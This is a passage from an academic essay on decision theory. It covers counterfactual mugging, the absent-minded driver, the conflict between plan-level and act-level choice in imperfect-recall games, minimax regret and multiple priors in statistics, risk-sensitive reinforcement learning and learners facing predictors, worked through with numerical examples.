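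Defenders of these theories often argue that agents who follow them end up richer. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses this standard using a version of Newcomb's problem where the boxes are transparent. He holds that the rational choice is to take both, since this guarantees an extra $1,000. Most people who take one box leave with a million, but he attributes this to the game rewarding irrational people.

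In counterfactual mugging, the standard does not even give a clear answer. With a prize of $200, payers gain $50 on average across heads and tails. Among people who saw tails, payers lose $100 and refusers lose nothing. Payers therefore do better only if we count the people who saw heads, and the two sides disagree about whether to count them.

A more practical worry is that a fraudster could exploit the agent by tossing a coin until it lands tails and only then asking for money. Barnett replies that this is a different game. If the agent knows the final toss will always be tails, a policy of paying never earns the reward for heads, so the best policy is to refuse. This defence depends on the agent having good prior beliefs about who is likely to make such offers.

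A symmetrical version of the game makes a stronger case for paying. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid after the other result. Either way, an agent that always pays ends up with $9,900, and one that always refuses ends up with nothing. This argument therefore does not require trading a loss in the actual world for a gain in a merely possible one.

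An agent that updates might still pay if it expects to reason in the same way after either result, because it can then treat its present choice as evidence of what it would have done after the other one. But if Omega asks for $100 after heads and $200 after tails, the two choices are no longer identical, and an agent willing to pay $100 might not pay $200. If it refuses both times, it gives up at least $9,800 for certain.

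That is a good reason not to be an agent that always refuses in the symmetrical game, but it does not settle Nesov's original case, where paying is better after heads and worse after tails. An agent that excluded only policies that do worse in every state would never refuse both times in the symmetrical game, but it could still refuse in the original one. To pay in the original game, it also has to give the heads branch its full prior weight after seeing tails.

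## Agents that cannot tell which decision they are facing

In Omega's game, the best plan differs from the best act because a predictor responds to the agent's policy. Forgetfulness can also make them differ, even without a predictor. An agent that cannot tell two of its choice points apart has to follow the same rule at both, so changing the rule changes what happens at each. Game theorists have argued over whether such an agent has a reason to abandon its best plan partway through. Dai thought that such cases also pose a problem for the independence axiom.

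### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he can only stay at a motel (payoff 1). He cannot tell the two exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

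If he must do the same thing at both, he can never get home, and his best plan is to drive on to the motel. But suppose he can randomise at each intersection, continuing with probability p. He then takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

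Now he reaches an intersection. On this plan, he passes the second intersection twice for every three times he passes the first, so he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. Suppose he keeps that belief and considers a new probability q, for this intersection and any later one. His expected payoff is

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q).

His expected payoff is highest at q = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to his plan of 2/3. He therefore wants to change the plan, although his tastes are the same and he always knew he would reach an intersection. Yet when evaluated from the start, continuing with probability 1/3 at both intersections has an expected payoff of only 1.

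The calculation is wrong because it holds the belief fixed while changing the behaviour that produced it. A driver who switches to 1/3 at any intersection would have done so at the first, and would therefore reach the second less often. The only probability the driver would not revise in this way is 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 at the start. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that in Leonard Savage's theory a state of the world does not depend on the agent's act, whereas "being at the second intersection" depends on what the driver did at the first.

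### Treating the other choice as fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one intersection can decide only what to do there and has to take his behaviour at the other as given, for example that he continues there with probability 2/3.

- Exiting now pays 0 if he is at the first intersection and 4 if he is at the second, so it is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
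- Continuing now pays 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 on average if he is at the first and 1 if he is at the second, so it is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. This is no coincidence. If he continues with probability q at the other intersection, he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + q), and continuing now beats exiting by

(4 − 6q) / (1 + q).

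The numerator is the slope of V at q, and the denominator is the average number of intersections he passes, so the gain from changing one act is zero exactly where V is flat. Piccione and Rubinstein had already considered this method and proved that a best plan always passes the test.

They were not persuaded that it is the only correct method. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver who changes his act now should not take this as evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also think the paradox is strongest when he cannot randomise. A driver who plans to continue thinks he is equally likely to be at either intersection, and prefers to exit, for an expected payoff of 2 rather than 1. A driver who plans to exit knows he is at the first intersection, and prefers to continue so that he can exit at the next. He therefore wants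 to depart from either plan, although "always continue" is plainly the better one.

The reply adds a case where the driver does control both intersections. A program tells him to continue with probability 2/3. He can type Y to obey, or N to replace it with a program that runs automatically from then on and continues with probability, say, 1/3. If he thinks he would have typed Y earlier, N looks better, with an expected payoff of 1.8 against 1.6. But a driver who always types N chooses only once, so he knows he is at the first intersection, where Y has the higher expected payoff, 4/3 against 1.

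Aumann and colleagues are right about the original driver, who cannot control what he does at the other intersection. Their argument does not cover a driver who can reset his later behaviour. That driver does best by following the plan without reconsidering it.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, proposes avoiding the difficulty by modelling the problem so that the same decision never occurs twice on a path. Two agents with the same goals replace the driver, and either may be called on first. Their only symmetric equilibrium is for each to continue with probability 2/3. However, there is another equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, more than the real driver can get from any plan, so the two-agent game is not quite the same problem.

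### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

The driver's belief of 3/5 comes from counting visits to intersections, a method called thirding. He could instead use a form of halving that counts trips, giving each complete trip its original probability and dividing that equally among the intersections on it. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and remembers no earlier waking. On waking, thirders give heads a probability of 1/3 and halvers give it 1/2.

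The driver also needs a view about what else changes when he changes his act. A causal decision theorist changes only the act at hand, while an evidential decision theorist assumes that he would make the same change at the other intersection. This gives four combinations:

| Belief | Decision theory | Continues with probability | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | Causal | 2/3 | 1.33 |
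| Thirding | Evidential | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Halving | Causal | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Halving | Evidential | 2/3 | 1.33 |

The second row fails because it counts some payoffs twice, as a commenter explained on Dai's 2009 forum post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. Thirding gives double weight to a trip past both intersections, and evidential reasoning then counts the trip's full payoff at each intersection.

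Causal halvers can lose money. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that fits the Sleeping Beauty case. At each waking, the agent can accept a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A causal halver values each bet at five cents and accepts. Half the time the agent wins $1.10, and half the time it loses $2 over two wakings, for an average loss of 45 cents. An evidential halver refuses because it recognizes that accepting once means accepting every time.

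Thirding is odd in its own way, because probabilities can change without new information. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that exits the highway at each of two intersections with probability 1/2. At the start, the chance of reaching the end of the highway is 1/4, so a $30 ticket that pays $100 for getting there is a bad buy. At an intersection, the passenger puts the chance at 1/3 and buys. The two judgments are consistent, because buying at every intersection earns $5 per trip on average. Trips that reach the second intersection involve two tickets and have a better chance of winning. So 1/3 is the right probability for bets that the passenger makes at every intersection.

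### When act-level choice finds the best plan

The two successful combinations in the table work more generally, but only in one direction. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) sets out a result that Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2022, building on Piccione and Rubinstein: every best plan is stable for an evidential halver, and every plan stable for an evidential halver is also stable for a causal thirder. Neither statement holds in reverse.

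In their counterexample, the agent has one rule, which it may apply twice, for choosing among L, C and R, and another for choosing between X and Y. If l, r, x and y are the probabilities of L, R, X and Y, a plan is worth 5lrx + ry.

- Choosing L or R with equal probability, and then X, is worth 5/4, the most possible.
- Choosing R and then Y is worth 1. Changing either rule alone gains nothing, so both kinds of agent can get stuck here.
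- Choosing C and then X is worth 0. A causal thirder is satisfied with it, because the payoff of 5 needs both L and R and one changed act cannot supply both. An evidential halver would change the whole rule and get 5/4.

An agent that evaluates acts can thus confirm a best plan without being able to find it. Sometimes evaluating acts and evaluating policies give exactly the same results. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), the equilibria are the same whether a responder who does not know the current round of offers commits in advance or decides on the spot.

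Imperfect recall also makes the best plan hard to find. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the size of the tree, but Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard with imperfect recall, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The stable plans for a causal thirder are exactly the points that satisfy the usual first-order conditions for a maximum of V. An agent can therefore look for a stable plan by repeatedly adjusting its probabilities in the direction that raises V, though the plan it finds may be far from the best.

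AI systems can face the same kind of problem as the driver with no memory. Tewolde and colleagues note that a system may run as many instances that share code but not information, or may have to delete private data. Their example is a recommendation system that runs separately on many phones. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, all users see the same content and the system learns little, so each copy should randomise.

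An agent may also be unable to tell whether it is acting in the real world or in a predictor's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses this idea to reconcile causal decision theory with the best policy in Newcomb's problem. If the agent gives equal credence to being real and being simulated, giving up the $1,000 costs it $1,000 if it is real and secures $1 million if it is simulated, for an average gain of $499,500.

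They extend the method to predictors whose response depends smoothly on the probabilities in the agent's policy. For each such problem, they construct beliefs about the agent's location that make the best policy stable for a causal decision theorist. If the response jumps, for example when a probability crosses a threshold, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs about location make the best policy stable. Even where the method works, the predictor may not run anything like a simulation. In that case, the agent's main reason to believe it might be inside the prediction seems to be that the belief leads to good choices, which is a weak reason to hold it.

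### Two copies and two vaccines

Dai's 2009 post *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* concerns uncertainty about your place in the world rather than about what the world is like. In its example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, button B gives vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works, so you press C.

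Dai argues that independence is reasonable for ordinary uncertainty because only one possible world is actual, so what would happen in the others should not affect what you want in this one. But the original and the clone are both actual, and it is better for the original to get vaccine B if the clone gets A, and vice versa. Treating "I am the original" as an event with probability 1/2 produces what looks like a violation of independence, since changing the clone's vaccine, which is the part common to both options, reverses the preference.

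Dai also considers describing the consequences for both people together. Pressing A then means "both of us get vaccine A" whichever person you are, and the probability of being the original no longer matters. He concludes that expected utility theory may not apply to this kind of uncertainty.

The second description shows why that conclusion is too strong. A mixture in the independence axiom yields one of its parts and never both, whereas here the original and the clone each receive a vaccine. "A for the original and B for the clone" is a single outcome with two components. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to be the one. The four possible outcomes are then worth:

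| | Clone gets A | Clone gets B |
|---|---|---|
| Original gets A | 0.5 | 1 |
| Original gets B | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent can rank every lottery over these four outcomes by expected utility, and so satisfy all four axioms. Dai is right that the probability of being the original cannot serve as the p in the axiom, but this means that the axiom does not apply to that probability, not that the agent violates it.

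The probability still matters for act-level choice. Suppose your copy will press C and you consider pressing A. Pressing A changes nothing if you are the original, but if you are the clone, both of you get vaccine A. So pressing A is worth 0.75, and pressing C is worth 1. But if your copy will toss a fair coin between A and B, every button is worth 0.75 to you, so tossing a coin is stable too. You can rule it out only by comparing whole plans or by assuming that your copy will change with you.

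When payoffs at different locations add up, this problem does not arise. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, finds that a causal thirder then maximises the expected total. Dai's objection applies when the payoffs interact, as with the vaccines. In reply to the post, Nesov said that the agent should choose a whole strategy, and that uncertainty about location constrains it to act the same way in situations it cannot tell apart. An updateless agent chooses this way, so it does not need a probability that it is the original or that it is at the first intersection.

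### A curved value and a linear utility

"Always continue" is worth 1 to the driver and "always exit" is worth 0, while continuing with probability 2/3 is worth more than either. The driver's strict preference for randomising resembles that of the mother with one treat and two children, which violates betweenness. But the driver's preference may not violate it, because there are two ways to randomise and they produce different lotteries.

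| | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise once, at the bar | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Randomise at each intersection | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

Only the first row is a mixture of the two fixed plans, and its value lies between theirs, as betweenness requires. Randomising at each intersection lets the driver continue once and then exit, which neither fixed plan allows. Piccione and Rubinstein credit John Isbell with showing in 1957 that an expected utility maximiser can gain from randomising at the moment of choice only if it may face the same choice twice without knowing it.

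V is curved because the driver applies p twice on some trips, so his chances of getting home and of reaching the motel depend on p². Expected utility is still linear in the probabilities of the final outcomes. Piccione and Rubinstein assume from the start that the driver's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the paradox does not require him to give up any of them.

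A driver who violates independence chooses from the same lotteries but may rank them differently. Under the risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p², continuing with probability p scores p² + 3p²(1 − p)². This score increases with p, so the risk-weighted driver never takes an exit and spends the night at the motel.

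## Choosing whole rules in advance in statistics and reinforcement learning

Statisticians and engineers often choose whole policies in advance for practical reasons. A statistician may fix a rule for turning data into a decision before collecting any data. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, producing a policy that covers every situation the agent might meet. The policy with the best average result usually still looks best later, but a policy chosen by its worst-case result often does not. If the environment responds to the policy itself, even the policy with the best average can stop looking best.

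### Rules chosen before the data

The mathematician Abraham Wald set out the standard framework in 1950. The unknown true state of the world, θ, determines how likely each possible set of data is. A decision rule δ assigns an act to every set of data, like an updateless agent's lookup table. U(δ, θ) is the rule's average payoff if θ is the true state.

A rule that does well in one state may do badly in another, so the statistician needs a way to weigh the states against each other:

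- *Bayesian.* Give each state a prior probability and maximise the average of U(δ, θ).
- *Maximin payoff.* Maximise the lowest value of U(δ, θ) over all the states.
- *Minimax regret.* Regret is the gap between U(δ, θ) and the payoff of someone who knew θ. Minimise the largest regret over all the states.
- *Several priors.* Work out the average payoff under each prior in a set, and maximise the lowest of these averages.

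A Bayesian who updates on the data will want to do what the rule prescribes, because the rule's score is an average over possible data. Maximin payoff and minimax regret need no prior, which is much of their appeal, but without a prior it is unclear what the statistician should believe after seeing the data. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, ask when a researcher who has seen the data would want to abandon a rule chosen by one of these criteria.

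Suppose a fair coin decides whether each patient in a trial gets an old or a new treatment, and each treatment either succeeds or fails. The economist Jörg Stoye derived the minimax regret rule for this problem in 2009. Count the new treatment's successes and the old treatment's failures. If the total is more than half the number of patients, choose the new treatment, and if it is less than half, choose the old one. If the success rates are μ₁ for the new treatment and μ₀ for the old, each patient adds to the count with probability

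½μ₁ + ½(1 − μ₀) = ½ + ½(μ₁ − μ₀),

so the count tends to exceed half exactly when the new treatment is better.

Suppose that 1,000 patients got the old treatment and 550 recovered, while 100 got the new one and 99 recovered. The count is 450 + 99 = 549 out of 1,100, just short of half, so the rule selects the old treatment. Yet 55% of patients recovered on the old treatment and 99% on the new one, and the standard error of the difference is only about two percentage points.

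A fair coin would almost never split the patients so unevenly, because the expected number in each group is 550, with a standard deviation of about 17. Handling such data badly therefore has almost no effect on how the statistician rates the rule in advance, but it matters a great deal to someone who has already seen the data.

Lim and Park work out what a person would have to believe to follow the rule willingly. Minimax regret can be treated as a game in which an opponent, Nature, picks a prior that makes the statistician's regret as large as possible. Statisticians call Nature's best choice a least favourable prior. The minimax rule is a best reply to it, so a Bayesian who started with that prior and updated it would do what the rule prescribes. In the treatment problem, every least favourable prior is certain that the two success rates differ by one exact amount, about 2.3 percentage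 points for 1,100 patients. No data can change that certainty, not even an observed difference of 44 points.

The same conflict can occur when two studies bear on one decision. Suppose a policy's effect in the target population may differ by up to 2 units from its effect in the first study's population, and by up to 1 unit from its effect in the second study's population. Under Lim and Park's conditions, the minimax regret rule ignores the first study. If the estimates are 5 in the first study and −0.05 in the second, each with a standard error of 1, the rule rejects the policy. But even after subtracting 2 for the difference between populations and 1.96 for sampling error, the first study suggests a benefit of more than 1 unit.

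Lim and Park also apply the minimax regret rule to a 2020 experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues with 500 Saudi men. The experimenters told a random half of the men how many other men supported women working outside the home, then offered all of them the chance to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men and 1 of the 16 uninformed men accepted. A one-sided test supports giving the information (p = 0.041). The minimax regret rule adds the 7 informed men who accepted to the 15 uninformed men who declined. The total of 22 is less than half of the 46 men, so the rule leads to withholding the information. Lim and Park find 18 subgroups in which the rule leads to withholding the information although a test at the 10% level supports giving it. They examined many overlapping subgroups, so some of these low p-values are probably due to luck, but the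 two rules still lead to different choices in those subgroups.

Such a conflict does not show which evaluation is mistaken. In most of the disagreements in the Saudi data, the minimax regret rule recommends providing the information and the test recommends withholding it. Lim and Park generally attribute this to the test being too cautious. They fault the minimax regret rule when it recommends withholding the information despite strong evidence that the information works, and when it recommends providing the information although the estimated effect is negative. These verdicts seem sensible, but they depend on a view about which beliefs are reasonable after seeing the data, and dynamic consistency alone cannot supply that view.

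### The sure-thing principle and sets of priors

Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle is the counterpart of independence for events without given probabilities. In Savage's example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and also if he knew that the Republican would. Savage concludes that the businessman should buy even though he does not know who will win.

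One of the axioms that Savage based on this idea requires that, if two acts have the same results outside some event, replacing those results with other shared ones does not change the agent's preference between the acts. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) prove in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that, for complete and transitive preferences, this axiom is equivalent to a formal version of the businessman's case-by-case reasoning.

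The Allais choices violate the axiom because the two pairs differ only in the shared prize on tickets 12 to 100. This version of the argument does not need reduction, because the tickets are the events and there are no separate stages of chance to combine.

Maximising the worst expected payoff over a set of priors can also violate the axiom. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, give an example with an urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest blue or green. The agent's priors all give red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of blue ranges from 1/6 to 1/2. The agent compares a bet that pays 1 if the ball is red or green with a bet that pays 1 if it is blue or green. The agent will learn whether the ball is green before getting paid.

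| Lowest expected payoff | Red or green | Blue or green |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| After "not green" | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| After "green" | 1 | 1 |
| Before the news, with the enlarged set of priors | 0.50 | 0.44 |

At first the agent prefers to bet on blue or green, because that bet has exactly a 2/3 chance of winning. But whichever news it gets, it will then think the other bet is at least as good, and after "not green" it will think the other bet is better. The businessman's reasoning therefore supports choosing the other bet from the start.

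The reversal occurs because different priors are worst at different times. Under the original set of priors, the chance of "not green" ranges from 1/2 to 5/6, and the chance of red given "not green" ranges from 2/5 to 2/3. These chances move in opposite directions, because more blue balls make "not green" more likely but red less likely given "not green". The agent takes this link into account before the news, but afterwards it considers only the second range.

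Epstein and Schneider remove the conflict by requiring the set of priors to be rectangular. For news with two possible results, this means that the set contains every prior of the form

p = αp₁ + (1 − α)p₂,

where α is any probability that the set allows for the first result, and p₁ and p₂ are any updated beliefs that it allows after each result. They prove that an agent that uses the worst prior at every stage satisfies both dynamic consistency and separability exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule.

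The last row of the table uses the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. The agent now prefers red or green from the start, so its plan agrees with its later choice. However, the enlarged set includes priors that give red a probability as low as 1/5 or as high as 5/9, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this example. They recommend their model for settings such as finance, where people naturally form beliefs about one period at a time. They also distinguish the probabilities the agent thinks might be true from the priors it uses for choosing, which also reflect its reasoning about later choices.

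The same repair looks stranger when each prior belongs to a person. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, consider a government that follows its climate experts when they all agree, and otherwise judges each policy by the most pessimistic expert's assessment. The experts all give low climate sensitivity a probability of 1/3, but they disagree about the probabilities of medium and high sensitivity. If the government expects to learn whether sensitivity is high, making the set of priors rectangular requires adding imaginary experts, including one who is certain that sensitivity is low. No real expert believes this, and the only reason to add such an expert is the timing of the news.

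A set that is rectangular for one sequence of information may not be rectangular for another. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, note that if an agent satisfies dynamic consistency and separability for every way of dividing the states into pieces of news, its preferences must obey Savage's sure-thing principle. This parallels Hammond's argument for independence. An agent can therefore violate the principle without inconsistency if it knows what it will learn and when, but not if it has to be ready for any kind of news.

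### Rules that a researcher will still want to follow

Lim and Park use a similar structure to propose rules that a researcher will not want to abandon. The researcher needs a probability μ(z) for each set of data z, and a set of beliefs Q(z) to use after seeing z. Q(z) might allow every state within a confidence interval, for example. In the payoff version of their criterion, the researcher maximises

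Σ μ(z) × [lowest expected payoff of δ(z) under any belief in Q(z)],

adding up over all possible data. The regret version minimises the corresponding average of the largest expected regrets. Each set of data has its own term in the sum, so the best rule prescribes the best act for every z.

For the payoff version, the axioms require expected utility for bets on the data, and Savage's axiom for acts that differ only after one set of data. Within each set of data, the researcher can still evaluate acts by their worst case, and can therefore violate the sure-thing principle for the unknown state θ, but not for the data.

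In the Saudi experiment, minimising the largest regret over an interval centred on the estimated effect means giving the information whenever the estimate is positive. This reverses the minimax regret rule's decision in all 18 subgroups. The same reasoning leads to choosing the new treatment in the trial with 1,100 patients.

If the researcher can choose any rule, the probabilities μ(z) do not affect their choice as long as none is zero, because changing the weight on one term does not change which act is best for that term. The researcher could wait for the data and then choose, as a sophisticated chooser would expect to do. Lim and Park add an advance ranking of rules that agrees with these later choices.

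The researcher then gives up the guarantee of the lowest possible worst-case regret. In the treatment problem this drawback disappears as the sample grows, because choosing the treatment with the higher observed success rate is also optimal for minimax regret in the limit. A drug regulator might reasonably prefer the guarantee if it has to follow a published rule, but a regulator that can overrule its own rule after seeing the results cannot rely on the guarantee.

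### Scoring whole runs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy. Its total reward over a run is called the return. Chance usually affects the return, so every policy produces a lottery over returns. Standard training aims for the highest expected return. Maximizing expected return is maximizing expected utility with the return as the utility, so it satisfies independence, and training can use the same kind of backward calculation as folding back a tree.

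A policy with a good average return can still have rare disasters, so some engineers instead score a policy by its conditional value at risk. This is the average return in the worst fraction α of cases, such as the worst half.

With α = ½, consider a sure return of 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 9 and 1:

- Alone, the sure return scores 4. The worst half of the gamble is always 1, so the gamble scores 1.
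- Mixed half and half with a sure 10, the sure return still scores 4, because the worst half of the mixture is always 4.
- Mixed in the same way, the gamble gives 1 a quarter of the time, 9 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise. Its worst half averages (1 + 9)/2 = 5.

Adding the same sure 10 to both options reverses the preference, which violates independence. The mean of the worst half is a special case of Buchak's risk-weighted rule in which utility equals the return and r(p) is zero up to p = ½ and 2p − 1 above it. An agent trained on this score can therefore have the same difficulties with plans as the risk-weighted agent in the Allais tree.

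Suppose a coin toss leads either to a sure 10 or to a choice between the sure 4 and the gamble. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) distinguishes several ways to use the measure in a sequence of choices. The agent can choose a policy at the start and keep to it, apply the measure again at each step to the rest of the run, or nest the measure, so that the score at each step is the mean of the worst scores at the next.

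| How the agent scores its options | Plan to take 4 | Plan to gamble | At the choice point | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 7 | 7.5 | 4 against 5 | Gambles, as planned |
| Worst half, policy fixed at the start | 4 | 5 | Follows the plan | Gambles, as planned |
| Worst half, applied afresh | 4 | 5 | 4 against 1 | Plans to gamble, then takes 4 |
| Worst half, nested | 4 | 1 | 4 against 1 | Takes 4, as planned |

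The agent in the second row is resolute and gives up separability, while the agent in the third row is naive and gives up dynamic consistency. The nested agent keeps both conditions but gives up reduction, since it scores the plan to gamble at 1 but would score the same chances in a single draw at 5.

An agent can follow a policy fixed at the start without remembering the whole tree. If it plans to gamble, the worst half of its runs are exactly those that reach the choice. Once it gets there, every remaining outcome belongs to the worst half, so it should maximise the ordinary average, which favours gambling by 5 to 4. This amounts to raising α from ½ to 1. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) explains that an agent can carry out the best advance policy by adjusting α in this way as the run unfolds.

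Because of the adjustment, the best act depends on the agent's luck so far as well as its present situation. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes training algorithms that handle this by adding information about the past to the agent's description of its situation. Jaffray's problem of comparing a huge number of plans is therefore easier for this measure than for preferences that violate independence in general. An engineer who trains an agent this way selects for good results in the worst runs as a whole, and should expect the agent to take more risk in some situations because of what has already happened.

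Nesting makes training simpler, because the agent can solve each step without considering earlier ones. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) adopts it for agents that are unsure how their environment works, so that the policy they choose at the start remains the best one when they learn more. But caution compounds with each step. With ten fair coin tosses and α = ½, a nested score counts only the run in which every toss lands on its worse side, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* gives an example with α = 0.1 in which a nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

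A nested score can also differ between policies that give the same results. *RA-PbRL* (2024), which concerns training from people's preferences between runs, constructs two policies with the same distribution of total reward. The measure gives both policies 0.41 when applied once to the whole run, but the nested version gives them 0.33 and 0.36. Training on the nested score would therefore select for a difference in timing that doesn't matter to someone who cares only about final results.

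*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the same trade-off between scores for whole runs, which are easy to interpret, and nested scores, which keep the agent's choices consistent over time. As α approaches zero, the methods converge on judging a policy by its worst possible return. The conflict between plans and acts then disappears, because improving the worst result of any part of a plan never lowers the worst result of the whole plan. But few engineers would want an agent that considers only the worst possible outcome.

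### Learners that face a predictor

Maximising expected return avoids these conflicts only if the environment does not respond to the agent's policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that do respond. In its main example, other drivers who know that a type of self-driving car always drives carefully may cut it off more often, so the results of careful driving depend on the car's policy as well as on what it does today.

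Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which estimate the expected return of each act in each situation and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner keeps trying every act, its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on, and its random exploration fades. They prove that it can settle only on a policy whose acts all have the highest expected return *given that policy*. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. The result holds because if some other act did better under the policy, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect that, and it would move away from the policy.

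In their version of Newcomb's problem, the learner takes one box with probability p, and a predictor fills the opaque box with a prize of 10 with the same probability p. The other box always contains 5. One box is therefore worth 10p on average, and both boxes are worth 5 + 10p. Taking both always looks better by 5, so the only ratifiable policy is p = 0, which has an expected return of 5. The value of a policy as a whole is

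V(p) = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest at p = 1, where it equals 10. The learner maximises an average and violates no axiom about lotteries. It misses the best policy because it compares acts while the prediction stays the same.

A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. Choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy, and its expected return of 5 is the highest possible. But a learner that takes the act with the highest estimate, apart from occasional exploration, never chooses both cities equally often, so its policy keeps changing. In experiments with a slightly uneven version of the problem, learners that gave higher-valued acts higher probabilities reliably found the right mixture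 if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

If payoffs depend smoothly on the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but learners may never reach one. Bell and colleagues tested learners on rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, with a reward of 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. The learners kept switching between the options in increasingly long cycles. Where there are several ratifiable policies, a learner may also settle on a poor one. For example, if a learner and its copy each get 2 when both choose *a*, 1 when both choose *b* and nothing when they choose differently, always choosing *b* is ratifiable.

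Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's probabilities directly. Bell and colleagues leave them for later work, but their Newcomb payoffs show how the usual method would behave. The slope of V is 5, the sum of two effects. Raising p makes the learner give up the sure 5 more often, which contributes −5, and it improves the prediction, which contributes +10. The usual method makes an act more likely when the reward that follows it is relatively high, so it responds only to the first effect and lowers p.

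Running complete policies and comparing their average returns detects both effects. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier studies usually found that learners assigning values to whole policies settle on the best of the policies they consider.

It also matters what the predictor responds to. Suppose it guesses the learner's actual act with 90% accuracy, whatever the policy. Taking one box is then worth 9 on average and taking both is worth 5 + 1 = 6, so even a learner that evaluates acts will take one box.

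| Training method | Predictor responds to the policy | Predictor guesses the act with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the value of each act | Both boxes: 5 | One box: 9 |
| Usual policy gradient | Both boxes: 5 | One box: 9 |
| Comparing whole policies | One box: 10 | One box: 9 |

Comparing whole policies is slower, because each policy needs many runs and the environment needs time to respond to it. If a company switched its cars at random between careful and aggressive driving each day, other drivers would not know which style to expect, so the trial would compare the two styles as acts. To compare them as policies, the company would have to use each style long enough for other drivers to expect it.

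## Completeness, transitivity and continuity

An agent that commits to a whole policy can violate the independence axiom without ever paying for something it could have kept for free. Commitment affects each of the other three axioms differently. An agent that refuses to complete a money pump is safe whatever its preferences, even if they are cyclic, so this defence may seem to excuse violations of every axiom. But cyclic preferences can leave the agent with no best policy to commit to. An agent with incomplete preferences needs only a mild form of commitment, and continuity hardly involves commitment at all.

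### Preferences that run in a circle

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a dean in 1955 who has three contracts for a job candidate: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in prestige costs only $500. But the candidate also prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up for the extra prestige.

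Suppose the candidate already holds the full professorship and the dean announces three offers in advance. First, the candidate can pay $20 to keep the job and end the talks. If they refuse, the dean will offer to swap the professorship for the associate post, and if they refuse again, for the assistant post. A sophisticated candidate works backwards. They would accept the assistant post at the third offer, so they would accept the associate post at the second. At the first offer, they are therefore choosing between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20, and they pay.

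A candidate who had resolved to refuse every offer would have kept the job and the $20. However, resolute choice starts by picking the best plan, and here every plan is worse than some other:

| Plan | What the candidate prefers to it |
|---|---|
| Refuse everything and stay a full professor | Assistant |
| Take the assistant post | Associate |
| Take the associate post | Full, with or without the $20 payment |
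| Pay $20 and stay a full professor | Full without paying; assistant |

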